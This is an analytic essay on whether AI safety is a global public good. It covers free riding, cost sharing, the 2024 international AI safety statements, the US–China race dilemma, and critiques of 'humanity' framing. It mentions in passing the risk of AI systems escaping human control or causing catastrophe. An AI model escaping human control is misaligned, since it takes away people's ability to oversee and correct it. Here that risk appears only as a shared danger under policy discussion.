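# AI risk as a common danger, and who bears its costs

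## What does it mean to call AI safety a global public good?

AI safety is the work of preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence systems. Harm from the most capable systems may reach people far from the country where a company built them. Scientists, governments and international bodies therefore often call AI safety a global public good, meaning that it benefits people worldwide, one country's use leaves no less for others, and nobody can withhold it from those who do not pay. The usual comparisons are a stable climate and the eradication of a disease.

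People dispute the phrase mostly because it leaves out who is harmed and who pays. A danger may threaten everyone but harm some people much more than others, and those who pay to prevent it may be people who neither created it nor gain most from its prevention. The theory of public goods, which economists worked out in the 1950s and 1960s, explains well why a group can fail to buy something that all its members want, but it does not settle who ought to pay.

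### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its supplier can keep people from using it. The American economist Paul Samuelson, who gave the theory of public goods its modern form in 1954, defined them by non-rivalry alone, calling them collective goods. Richard Musgrave added non-excludability a few years later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the now standard definition, which requires a public good to be non-rival and non-excludable. The two properties yield four types of good.

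| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common good: fish in the open ocean |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

Technology and law can change whether something is a public good. Radio broadcasts were once a public good because a station could not easily stop anyone from tuning in, but encryption turned many of them into club goods. Anyone can use a scientific idea unless somebody patents it or keeps it secret.

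A good can be public even if people benefit from it unequally. In a 1955 passage that appears in KEI's *Social Goods*, a collection of definitions, Samuelson used national defence and an outdoor circus as examples. Two people who share a supply of bread divide the total between them, but each person consumes the full amount of a public good, so they consume equal quantities. The same army defends two citizens, but the one who lives by the border may value it highly while the pacifist would rather not have it, and neither can opt out.

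### Samuelson's condition and the free rider

How much of a public good should a group buy? With bread, each person buys until the next loaf is worth no more to them than its price, since only one person can eat it. One more unit of a public good serves everybody at once, so its worth to the group is the sum of its worth to each member. Samuelson's condition follows: supply the good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefit (the value to each of one more unit) equals marginal cost (what that unit costs to produce). For three countries A, B and C,

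MB_A + MB_B + MB_C = MC.

Short of that point, another unit adds more value than it costs. Beyond it, another unit adds less.

A country that acts alone counts only its own marginal benefit, not the benefits to other countries. Country A stops buying safety where MB_A = MC, which is too early because each further unit is normally worth less than the one before. Free riding reduces the amount further, because a country that can benefit from others' contributions without contributing has no reason to buy even what it would have bought alone.

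Mancur Olson built a general theory of groups on this point. In *Collective action*, Olson (2008) argued that a shared interest need not give any member of a group a reason to act on it. Farmers who would all gain from a tariff get it whether or not they pay dues to the organisation that lobbies for it, and one farmer's dues will almost never decide the outcome. The incentive to act also shrinks sharply as the group grows. In a group of ten identical members, each receives a tenth of the benefit of its own effort; in a group of a million, each receives a millionth. So small groups of large firms often organise, while consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed mostly do not. Olson concluded that collective action tends on the whole to favour those who are already well placed. A handful of AI companies would find it far easier to act together than would the billions of people their products may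 affect.

Writers on AI have adopted this argument with few changes. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), each actor gains when others invest in safety and prefers that others bear the cost. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, points out that companies pay for safety measures whose benefits they cannot fully capture, so markets are likely to supply too little safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) says that competition between developers could lead to a race to the bottom, with less safety than is best for society and less than the companies themselves would prefer.

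According to the same work, a common interest is always the interest of some group, and people outside the group may not share it. Companies in a price war, for example, face a collective action problem because all of them would earn more if they could agree to stop, but their customers are better off because the companies can't agree.

People free ride less than the theory predicts. In a typical laboratory game described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ten players receive €10 each and choose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone gives everything, each player leaves with €20. A player who gives nothing while the other nine give everything leaves with €28, so a purely selfish player gives nothing. Real players usually contribute between 40% and 60% of the amount that would be best for the group, though contributions fall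 as the game goes on and rise when players can talk face to face. Experiments on students with €10 are weak evidence about governments with rivals, but they do suggest that governments are more likely to contribute too little than to contribute nothing.

### Three countries and one unit of safety

Suppose a unit of AI safety, say a year of thorough testing of new models, costs 10. It is worth 6 to country A, 3 to country B and 2 to country C. No country will buy it alone, since even A would pay 10 for something worth 6. Together, the benefit would be worth 11 to them, more than the 10 it costs, so by Samuelson's reasoning they should buy it.

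Everything then depends on the bill.

| Country | Value of the unit | Equal share | Gain or loss | Share in proportion to benefit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3.33 | +2.67 | 5.45 | +0.55 |
| B | 3 | 3.33 | −0.33 | 2.73 | +0.27 |
| C | 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | 1.82 | +0.18 |
| All | 11 | 10 | +1 | 10 | +1 |

The group gains exactly 1 either way, but whether each member gains depends on how the shares are set. With equal shares, B and C would be better off without the unit and would refuse it if given a free choice. With shares in proportion to benefit, all three come out ahead.

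Under equal shares, the unit of safety is what economists call a Hicks-Kaldor improvement, meaning that the winner gains enough to compensate the losers. Country A, which gains 2.67, could give B and C the 1.67 that they lose between them and still keep 1. But the change qualifies even if A never compensates them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no reason to believe that winners always do. A Pareto improvement is a stricter standard, which requires that somebody gains and nobody loses. The unit of safety meets it only if A pays at least 5, B no more than 3 and C no more than 2.

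The idea of sharing costs in proportion to benefit goes back to the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, whose scheme charges each person according to marginal benefit. Its weakness is that nobody can observe benefits directly. If C reports that the unit is worth 1.4 to it instead of 2, the reported total is 10.4 and the purchase still goes ahead. C pays 1.35 instead of 1.82, which more than triples its gain. But if B also understates its benefit by 0.6, the reported total drops to 9.8, which is less than the cost, and the three countries buy nothing. Samuelson, in *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure*, wrote of the "fatal inability" of any decentralised market or voting mechanism to reach the optimum. Later economists designed payment schemes in which participants do best by reporting their benefits honestly, but the best known of these needs large side payments to work.

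### What a poor country's low figure means

In practice, values like the 6, 3 and 2 assumed in the example measure willingness to pay, which depends on a country's wealth. If C is poor, 2 may be all it can spare from clinics and schools. If C's people had A's income, they might be willing to pay 8 for protection from the same danger.

C pays least under proportional shares, but measuring benefit by willingness to pay can still put it at a disadvantage when countries decide what to buy. If C were willing to pay only 0.5 instead of 2, the total would fall to 9.5, which is less than the cost. The purchase would then fail Samuelson's condition, even if C's people would suffer most without it. For the same reason, when two safety projects cost the same, the one that addresses a rich country's worries will tend to be chosen.

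Samuelson knew that efficiency could not settle this. Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, a history of Samuelson's theory, stresses that the condition does not identify a single best outcome. Infinitely many outcomes satisfy it, each with a different distribution of welfare, and choosing among them requires an ethical judgement about whose welfare counts for how much. Samuelson did not think economists could derive that judgement scientifically. The economist Julius Margolis objected in 1955 that this took for granted the hardest part of the problem, deciding who deserves what, and left economists only the easier calculation.

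According to the encyclopedia article *Public Expenditures*, Knut Wicksell, an earlier Swedish economist on whom Samuelson drew, held that tax shares cannot be just unless the underlying distribution of income is proper. For AI safety, this means that paying in proportion to benefit is fair only to the extent that the starting incomes were fair or the shares are adjusted for need. Governments negotiating over costs can use other rules, such as ability to pay or responsibility for the danger.

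### Summed effort, weakest link, single best effort

So far a unit of safety has been a unit of safety, whoever pays for it. Often that is wrong. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in which separate contributions combine into the amount that everyone enjoys. Write g for what each country contributes and G for the amount that results:

- summed effort: G = g_A + g_B + g_C
- weakest link: G = the smallest of the three
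- single best effort (or "best shot"): G = the largest of the three

Who carries the burden depends on whether a given AI outcome depends on one actor or on some combination of many. Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum leave this question open in work that the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises.

**Summed effort.** A shared pool of incident reports and test results is a clear example of summed effort in AI, since each contribution adds to what the others know. Blomquist and colleagues instead use the joint development of standards for assessing safety, and they add that broad participation matters because developers might otherwise move to places with lighter rules. That worry fits a weakest-link problem better, because if developers can all move to the country with the lightest rules, that country sets the standard.

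Where efforts do add up, the party that values the good most tends to pay more than its share. If a unit in the earlier example instead costs 5, and the countries value a second unit at 4, 2 and 1, country A buys the first unit because it is worth 6 to A. B and C contribute nothing, so A pays the whole cost for 55% of the benefit. A does not buy the second unit, which is worth only 4 to A but 7 to the three countries together, so the group ends up with one unit when it should have two.

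Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, derived both the undersupply and the uneven split of costs, and compared these results with the military spending of NATO members. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Belgium 3.7%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The fit is loose, since Portugal, one of the smallest and poorest members, spent 7.7%. Olson called the uneven split the "exploitation of the great by the small", where "great" means only the party with the highest absolute demand. A populous poor country could be that party, and Olson and Zeckhauser noted that the sharing would then be very regressive.

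They also found that the tendency towards lopsided shares disappears in an all-out war or a time of exceptional insecurity, when a country may spend everything it can on defence whatever its allies do. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American strength grew. AI safety would benefit from this exception only if governments came to fear AI roughly as they fear invasion.

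Global protection may depend on the weakest link, because unsafe AI development anywhere could create risks for everyone. Blomquist and colleagues therefore suggest basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where companies develop or deploy AI. They compare this to disease surveillance, where an outbreak in an unwatched region can cross any border. If countries A and B monitor at level 8 and C monitors at level 2, the world's protection is 2. Another unit of effort in A would not change that, while another unit in C would raise protection for all three countries to 3.

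The countries with the least capacity therefore bear the burden of reaching a standard that others may have set with their own budgets in mind. Rich countries have a strong selfish reason to help them, because money spent in C protects A better than money spent at home.

Some problems need solving only once, so the outcome depends on the **single best effort**. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of a breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) sketches an institution that could attempt such work, an AI Safety Project modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with large computing resources and leading experts from many countries. Under this rule, whoever is best placed to succeed pays for the work and everyone else waits. Second-best efforts are wasted,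 except as insurance against the leader's failure. The country or company that pays also chooses which problem to solve.

Theory predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule, where a country that slackens lowers its own protection, and the most under the best-shot rule, where one good effort makes all others unnecessary. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction with players who moved in sequence and strongly confirmed it. The finding is only partly reassuring, because it concerns people who could contribute and chose whether to. A government that lacks inspectors and engineers is not free riding, and better incentives will not supply them.

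Many real measures combine the three types. If one laboratory found a reliable way to verify models, the discovery would be a single best effort. But it would protect people only if every developer of dangerous systems used it, which is a weakest-link problem, and different people would have to pay for that.

### Safety as an outcome and the tools that produce it

The term "global public good" fits AI safety best when safety means a low chance that AI systems cause a worldwide catastrophe. If that chance falls, it falls for everyone, and no government could sell its citizens private protection from the risk. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish this outcome from the tools and resources that produce it, and the tools seem to fit the term less well.

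Computing power, research funding and specialist staff are private goods. A processor that is running one laboratory's tests cannot run another's at the same time, and its owner can refuse access. A test suite or evaluation method is non-rival, since any number of people can copy it, but its maker can keep it secret, which makes it a club good until somebody publishes it. Developers can also refuse access to their models, so even the AI Safety Project proposed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* would need agreements with the leading developers to obtain it.

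Owners of AI safety tools and methods have reasons not to share them. Better methods for interpreting the inner workings of a model can improve oversight, but they can also help a rival build a stronger model. A state competing over AI may therefore keep such a method to itself, even where sharing it would make everyone safer. Blomquist and colleagues list tools that carry less of this risk, including incident response plans, shutdown mechanisms and monitoring for harmful content. Alignment research, which aims to make systems pursue the goals people intend, is harder to separate from work that makes them more capable.

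AI safety is less uniform than the phrase "global public good" implies, because it covers more than preventing worldwide catastrophe. Blomquist and colleagues include bias and violations of privacy in their definition. A check that stops a hiring system from discriminating in one country protects applicants there. It is a local public good at most, and a company can leave it out in other markets. The bodies that use the phrase also apply it to different things, including safety protocols, scientific knowledge and the capacity to govern.

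A country without computing power, experts or access to models can still benefit when others lower the risk of catastrophe. But it has little influence over which risks they test for, and it cannot easily check the quality of the tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, holds that coalitions are often better placed than single companies or countries to address AI risks. It also acknowledges that better tools for managing risk do little by themselves to distribute benefits fairly or create checks on power.

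## Who presents AI risk as a common danger, and what is the case for doing so?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research laid much of the groundwork for modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable systems. The statement does not name anyone who should reduce the risk or pay for reducing it, which may be why so many people who compete with or criticise one another could sign it.

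Calling something a priority also does not specify what the world should produce. Between July and September 2024, four groups gave different answers, all in the language of public goods.

### Four texts from 2024

The narrowest answer came from senior scientists from China and the West, who met in Venice in September 2024 for the third International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS). *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an announcement by the research group FAR.AI, lists three winners of the Turing Award for computing among the participants, Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that loss of control over AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that nobody yet has the science to prevent this. It concludes that because the risks are global,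 the world must recognise AI safety as a global public good and work towards governing the risks globally.

They proposed that national safety authorities agree on how to register models, report incidents and respond to emergencies. Before deploying any model above certain capability thresholds, developers would have to make a "safety case", an argument strong enough to convince scientists that the system is safe. Independent auditors would check it. Global funds would pay for safety research and for ways to verify what developers and other states claim. Versions of the statement differ on how large the funds should become. The one Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets a target of a third of AI research and development, while another says only "a significant fraction". Neither explains how the scientists arrived at the amount.

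The statement's authors never define the good. Blomquist and colleagues, who compared all four texts, take it to be safety protocols and verification methods.

Later that month, 21 researchers and policy specialists signed the Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of AI at the UN General Assembly. On the same reading, the good for them is scientific knowledge of what AI can do and how it can go wrong, which becomes more valuable as more countries contribute to it. A Chinese working report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, had come out in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It treats the capacity to govern AI as the good, and safety as one aim of governance alongside reliability and fairness. The broadest text is *Governing AI for Humanity*, by a UN advisory body, which proposed a scientific panel, a standards exchange, a capacity-building network and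 a global fund. Blomquist and colleagues find several layers of public goods in it, but in the passage they quote, the UN body applies the phrase only to pooled scientific knowledge.

Most of these goods fit the economic definition only in part.

| Text | What the good is | Fit with the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Venice statement | Safety and verification methods | Non-rival, but owners can keep them secret |
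| Manhattan Declaration | Scientific knowledge | Non-rival, but excludable until somebody publishes it |
| Chinese working report | Capacity to govern | Any country can copy a rule, but trained officials are scarce |
| *Governing AI for Humanity* | Knowledge, standards, capacity and infrastructure | Mixed; computing power is a private good |

All of them are means to a low chance of worldwide catastrophe, but the choice of means matters a good deal when deciding what to fund. A finance minister who agreed to fund "AI safety as a global public good" might be paying for methods of auditing frontier models (the most capable at a given time) under the Venice text, or for computing centres in poorer countries under the UN text.

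The four texts are also weaker evidence of a wide consensus than their number suggests, because the same people were involved in several of them. Bengio signed the 2023 sentence, took part in Venice, helped put forward the Manhattan Declaration and now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

### How China and the UN use the phrase

Governments have since applied the phrase to AI itself. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". Only the tenth of its thirteen points deals mainly with safety, calling for risk assessments, tiered controls and shared information about threats. Most of the others concern infrastructure, data, industrial use and help for developing countries. At the conference that issued the plan, Premier Li Qiang also spoke about harnessing AI as a global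 public good, and his first suggestion was wider access, according to WIPO's *Global Solidarity in the AI Era*.

A year later Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, told the same annual conference that China is "always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI". He promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with bodies such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Economists would classify most of this differently. A training place is a private good because it goes to one person, while the weather system is a club good because it could serve any number of countries but China decides which ones get it. Xi's "public goods" are roughly what others call "aid", and a country that floods every year may well want the warnings more than it wants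 audits of frontier models.

China's description of AI as a public good fits better where developers release their models openly, which the Action Plan encourages. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them without leaving less for others, though running the model still takes chips. But the developer can then no longer withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous, so making AI a public good can work against the public good of AI safety.

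The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the Dialogue, called for "transforming artificial intelligence into a global public good", with safety by design and human oversight. Here too, the proposed public good is AI, and safety is a condition on it.

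More than 1,500 written submissions preceded the meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs' summary, as described in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, leans toward the governments' priority. One of its areas of agreement covers divides in computing power, data and skills, and another is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

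The United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, took a different approach. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), it took part in Geneva at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty. Later that month, 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Scientists adopted the vocabulary of common danger partly to bring the United States and China together, but it has become, at least in part, something China offers to other countries.

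### Why act together?

The case for the common-interest framing, which describes AI risk as a danger to everyone that everyone has reason to reduce, begins with how failures spread. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026) relay a warning from Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, that so many financial institutions now depend on the same few AI models and cloud providers that one exploited weakness can spread rapidly. If banks in London and Nairobi run the same model, an attacker who learns to fool it in one city can try the same method in the other, and neither country's regulator can fix the model.

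This kind of failure crosses borders through contracts, so it reaches the shared supplier's customers first and other people only indirectly. *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (2024) holds that no country can manage AI safety in isolation. It also reports that countries with more advanced AI face more frequent risks and incidents, though those countries may simply record more of them. A system that escaped human control, or a disease engineered with AI's help, would come closer to threatening everybody.

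Rivals also share an interest in avoiding disaster, but that does not always restrain them. Suppose two states each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast. A state that goes fast while the other is careful gains a lead worth 5, and the careful state loses 5. Each state that goes fast also adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which each would lose 1,000, which is an expected loss of 1 for each state. The first state's results are as follows.

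| First state's choice | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | −6 |
| Fast | +4 | −2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast and each gets a payoff of −2 when they could have had 0. Blomquist and colleagues describe the dilemma as a real obstacle because states hesitate to invest in safety when they fear that competitors will put the same resources into offensive capabilities or economic advantage.

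Now let each fast state raise the chance of catastrophe by a full percentage point, an expected loss of 10. Going fast against a careful rival yields −5, which is worse than 0. Going fast against a fast one yields −20, which is worse than the −15 from staying careful. Both states now slow down without any treaty. In general, a state in this example will be careful by itself when

p × D > L,

where p is the added chance of catastrophe, D the damage to that state and L the value of the lead. A great power that believes the danger is large enough resembles what Olson called a privileged group, one with a member that gains enough from a good to supply it even if nobody else helps.

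The framing can therefore help in two ways. If governments underestimate p or D, a trusted assessment of the common danger may change what each does even without an agreement. The UN panel attempted such an assessment when it warned that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. If the prize is larger than each state's expected loss, they need an agreement, and each must be able to check that the other is keeping it, which is why the scientists in Venice gave verification so much space.

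Gardels draws hope from the Pugwash Conference, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957. He credits it with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The precedent shows that rivals can cooperate on a danger while still competing, though it is hard to tell how much the governments would have done without the scientists.

Some cooperation doesn't require a treaty. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, held a forum in Shanghai in July 2024. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, argued there that the United States and China both gain from sharing good practice in safety and evaluation. Matt Sheehan, a fellow at Carnegie, recommended "safety in parallel", in which experts in each country first compare methods and improve safety at home, and leaders can seek an agreement later.

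The economic argument, that markets supply too little safety, supports spending public money on it but does not show how much. At the Shanghai forum, Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, proposed giving 10% of AI research and development to safety, while the law professor Ji Weidong supported giving a third. Samuelson's condition cannot settle the figure, because nobody can yet accurately measure the benefit of a little more safety. The argument is more useful for identifying neglected work. Wei Kai, of a Chinese government research academy, said at the forum that third-party testers provide a public good because they lower the cost of safety for the whole industry.

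The same reasoning supports joint institutions. If every country needs to know how dangerous new models are, one panel can assess the evidence for all of them so that they don't each have to do it. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay also want a trust fund, like the one that supports the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so that governments and researchers with little money can take part.

### What Blomquist and colleagues doubt

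Blomquist and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the framing, published the fullest examination of it in March 2025. The sixteen authors come from institutions in Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere, and do not all endorse every point. Their paper sets out a research agenda and recommends no particular policy. They add three goods that came up at a workshop to those in the 2024 texts. One of the three is human agency, meaning people's ability to make real choices and keep control of decisions. The paper concludes that no single version captures everything that AI safety involves.

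Their first worry is accountability. People now often hold leading developers, and the states where they work, responsible for making AI safe, which gives critics somebody to press. If safety becomes a duty of all humanity, each party can wait for the others. A company that should have tested its model properly can instead call for a global testing fund.

Blomquist and colleagues think starting locally offers some protection. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, American regulators tightened their own rules, and international standards later drew on that work. Aviation and food safety developed in much the same way. At each stage, a particular person or body had to act. But nuclear regulators could learn from the accident because it was survivable and mostly local. The signatories of the 2023 statement feared that an AI catastrophe would be neither,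 so starting locally is better suited to harms involving hiring systems and power grids than to the risk of extinction.

Another difficulty is that safety research overlaps with capability research, which makes states reluctant to share safety methods. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Some safety measures also require advanced AI. Companies can exploit the overlap by presenting ordinary product improvements as safety work, a practice known as safety-washing. And a company that expects to have to share its safety research has less reason to fund it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries, or rules that let developers disclose the principle of a method while withholding sensitive details. These would help with some methods, but a rival can often make good use of the principle alone.

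Governments of poorer countries may also see safety requirements as an obstacle to growth, as many saw limits on carbon emissions. In the climate talks, that concern led to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. Some people reply that safe AI will eventually make every economy so much richer that the division of costs hardly matters. Blomquist and colleagues answer that a promise of future wealth doesn't justify developing countries ignoring distribution. Countries that have no say in the rules now may miss the early benefits and be left out of later decisions.

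They leave for future research the question of how far talk of global public goods has ever driven collective action. The reasoning about incentives behind the framing is sound, but so far there is very little evidence that using this language changes what governments do.

### The COVID-19 vaccine objection

Blomquist and colleagues also cite Nivedita Saksena's 2021 criticism of the theory of public goods, in *Global Justice and the COVID-19 Vaccine*. The theory calls for state action where private incentives fall short. Saksena argues that it therefore presents the state as a helper of the market when it could be a provider, and that it draws attention away from unequal structures and the barriers that keep people from getting what they need.

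Vaccines show that correcting a market failure can leave an injustice in place. The end of a pandemic is a public good, but a dose is a private good, and the knowledge of how to make one is non-rival but excludable by patent. Even if subsidies had led companies to make the efficient number of doses, rich countries could still have bought the first ones, and patent holders could still have stopped factories in poorer countries from making their own.

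The same could happen with AI. Governments could fund the ideal amount of safety research while a few companies and states still decided which dangers it addressed. Blomquist and colleagues mention a rights-based approach as an alternative, which would give different answers. If a biased system wrongly refuses someone a job, that person has a complaint against the employer or the developer even if fixing the system would cost more than the total benefit.

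Economists can fairly reply that Samuelson never claimed to settle distribution. One can consistently hold that the world buys too little safety and divides the costs unjustly. Saksena's criticism is better understood as a claim about what happens when governments adopt the language, and the evidence for that claim is mixed. The UN advisory body's report calls pooled knowledge a public good, but it also proposes a global fund to narrow the gap between countries. Xi warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI" in the same speech in which he offered public goods to developing countries. So the language does not always obscure questions of justice, though speeches are easy to make and the money promised so far is modest.

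### Assigning duties by name

People can call AI safety a public good and still name the parties who must act, just as national defence protects everyone in a country and the tax office still bills each household separately.

The Venice statement assigns some duties to particular parties. It asks frontier developers to prove their systems safe, the states that regulate them to require independent audits, and national authorities to prepare for emergencies. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay propose that developers publish their safety protocols and release new systems only after independent tests. An inspector could check whether a particular company had done any of the things asked of developers. The scientists in Venice were much vaguer about money. They asked states, philanthropists, corporations and experts to enable safety research together, but didn't say how much each should contribute.

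Specific duties like these largely resolve the worry about accountability. They also reduce the worry about development if they depend on what a model can do. Under the Venice proposal, models below the warning thresholds need only limited testing, so a Kenyan start-up with a small crop-advice model would face few new costs. Kenyans might still lose out if rules elsewhere delayed better models they wanted to use.

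Naming duties does less to address the overlap between safety and capability. If anything, a named duty to share a method makes the problem worse, because the company or state that holds the method knows exactly what it would give up. Duties to test, report and withhold dangerous systems avoid most of this problem, since they require a developer to reveal results but not necessarily techniques.

Saksena's objection also holds in part. Negotiators who assign the duties still have to choose a fair rule for dividing the costs, and they cannot derive one from the theory of public goods.

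The larger obstacle is political. A text that names nobody is easy to sign, but each duty added to it gives somebody a reason to refuse. In the Paris climate negotiations, according to an account cited by Blomquist and colleagues, powerful states pushed to reduce the legally binding commitments that mattered most to smaller, more exposed states. As one remedy, the scientists in Venice suggested making market access conditional on meeting global standards. That could influence a company that needs foreign customers, but it gives other countries much less leverage over the United States or China, whose developers have very large home markets.

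## What do critics say that talk of "humanity" leaves out?

The scientists and governments who describe AI as a common danger disagree about who should act, but they mostly agree that it threatens humanity as a whole. Critics reply that people's stakes in AI risk are very unequal, that safety tests miss the harms that matter most in much of the world, and that a small group has presented its own worries as everybody's.

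### Equal stakes

Written out, the objection about stakes has four steps:

1. To call AI a danger to humanity suggests that everyone has roughly the same stake in reducing it.
2. A person's stake depends on how likely the danger is to reach them, how much they would lose and how well they could cope.
3. People differ a great deal in all of these.
4. So the phrase misdescribes the danger, and a government that relies on it will protect some people too little.

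Risk analysts often write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where vulnerability covers both loss and the ability to cope. The bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues apply this formula to AI in *AI and the falling sky* (2024). Suppose an AI system that manages electricity has a 10% chance of failing badly this year. In a rich country, 80% of people depend on it, and 5% of those would suffer lasting harm from a failure. In a poor country, only 40% depend on it, but half of those would suffer lasting harm, because few clinics have generators and few households have savings. The risk to an average resident is 0.4% in the rich country (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.05) and 2% in the poor one (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5), which is five times as high despite half the exposure.

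The German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution* (1986) that modern dangers may catch up with everyone in the end. Nuclear fallout and industrial pollution cross borders and eventually harm the people who profit from producing them, which Beck called the boomerang effect. "Even the rich and powerful are not safe from them," he wrote, adding that such dangers also threaten property and profit. Curran (2013), in *Risk society and the distribution of bads*, reads Beck as claiming that an egalitarian logic of risk will replace the hierarchy of class. *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, however, concludes that risk has reinforced the existing distribution of advantages. According to an LSE review, Curran's later book uses climate change and the 2008 financial crisis to argue that the risks societies produce make class inequality worse.

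Beck was more guarded than this reading suggests. In the same chapter, he acknowledges that some people are more affected than others, partly along class lines, and he attacks the use of averages. When German experts reported that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average", Beck compared this to saying that two men ate an apple each on average when one of them ate both. *Risk and the New Modernity*, a review of his book, also quotes him on a "systematic attraction between extreme poverty and extreme risk", with the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India as an example.

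Harm also takes time to reach the people who cause it. If a company profits from a dangerous product for ten years before the damage reaches its owners, they have much less reason to want it stopped than the people it harms in the first year.

In *The geology of mankind?*, Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg (2014) object to the claim that the human species as a whole caused climate change. They argue that humankind in general neither created the fossil economy nor keeps it going, and that blaming the species is bad analysis and an obstacle to action. Their objection applies even more easily to AI, since most people burn some fuel but only a few companies train frontier models. But the objection concerns who causes a danger, and one can believe that AI threatens everyone without believing that everyone is responsible for it. The Venice statement, which puts duties on developers, takes roughly that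 position.

The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty wrote that in the climate crisis "there are no lifeboats for the rich". Malm, Hornborg and others objected that there plainly are. Jessica Barnes pointed out that a fire in a wealthy neighbourhood does less damage to households with insurance and a car to flee in. In his reply in *Whose Anthropocene?*, Chakrabarty (2016) agreed that climate change hurts the poor more, but held that unchecked warming would reach everyone. He therefore rejects the first step of the argument, because people can all be in danger without being in equal danger. He recommends both zooming in to see injustice between people and zooming out to see what the species is doing to the planet.

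He also had a political reason for speaking of a common danger. Rich nations "were never known for their altruism", so an appeal to their own interests and those of their grandchildren is more likely to move them. Scientists who hope to persuade the American and Chinese governments reason in much the same way.

Chakrabarty then conceded that if the rich did escape and everybody else died, the species would still have survived, because the survivors would be human. This helps his critics more than he seems to have intended, because it implies that a policy whose only goal is the survival of humanity could succeed while billions of people died.

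Aditya Singh and Daniel Vale take the objection furthest. In an essay for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies AI's effects on society, Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, argue that whether a risk is existential depends on exposure and vulnerability as well as on the hazard. They give three kinds of example:

- **Weapons:** rich countries develop autonomous weapons and use them mostly in poorer ones. A UN panel reported on such weapons in Libya in 2021.
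- **Work:** chatbots threaten call centres in places such as the Philippines, where people who lose their jobs have little to fall back on. A press report from 2021 found that companies were using bots almost 25% of the time, up from less than 10% before the pandemic.
- **Environment:** poorer countries supply many of the raw materials for AI and receive much of the electronic waste.

Singh and Vale claim that these risks are as large and as morally significant as those of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Their examples do not establish this, because a region can recover from losing an industry but extinction is permanent. Singh and Vale show more convincingly that the same technology can be an inconvenience in one country and a threat to survival in another.

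### How far "extinction spares nobody" goes

The best reply to all this is that if an AI system killed every human being, everyone would be exposed and lose their life, and money would not help anyone cope. In that case, the third step of the argument is false.

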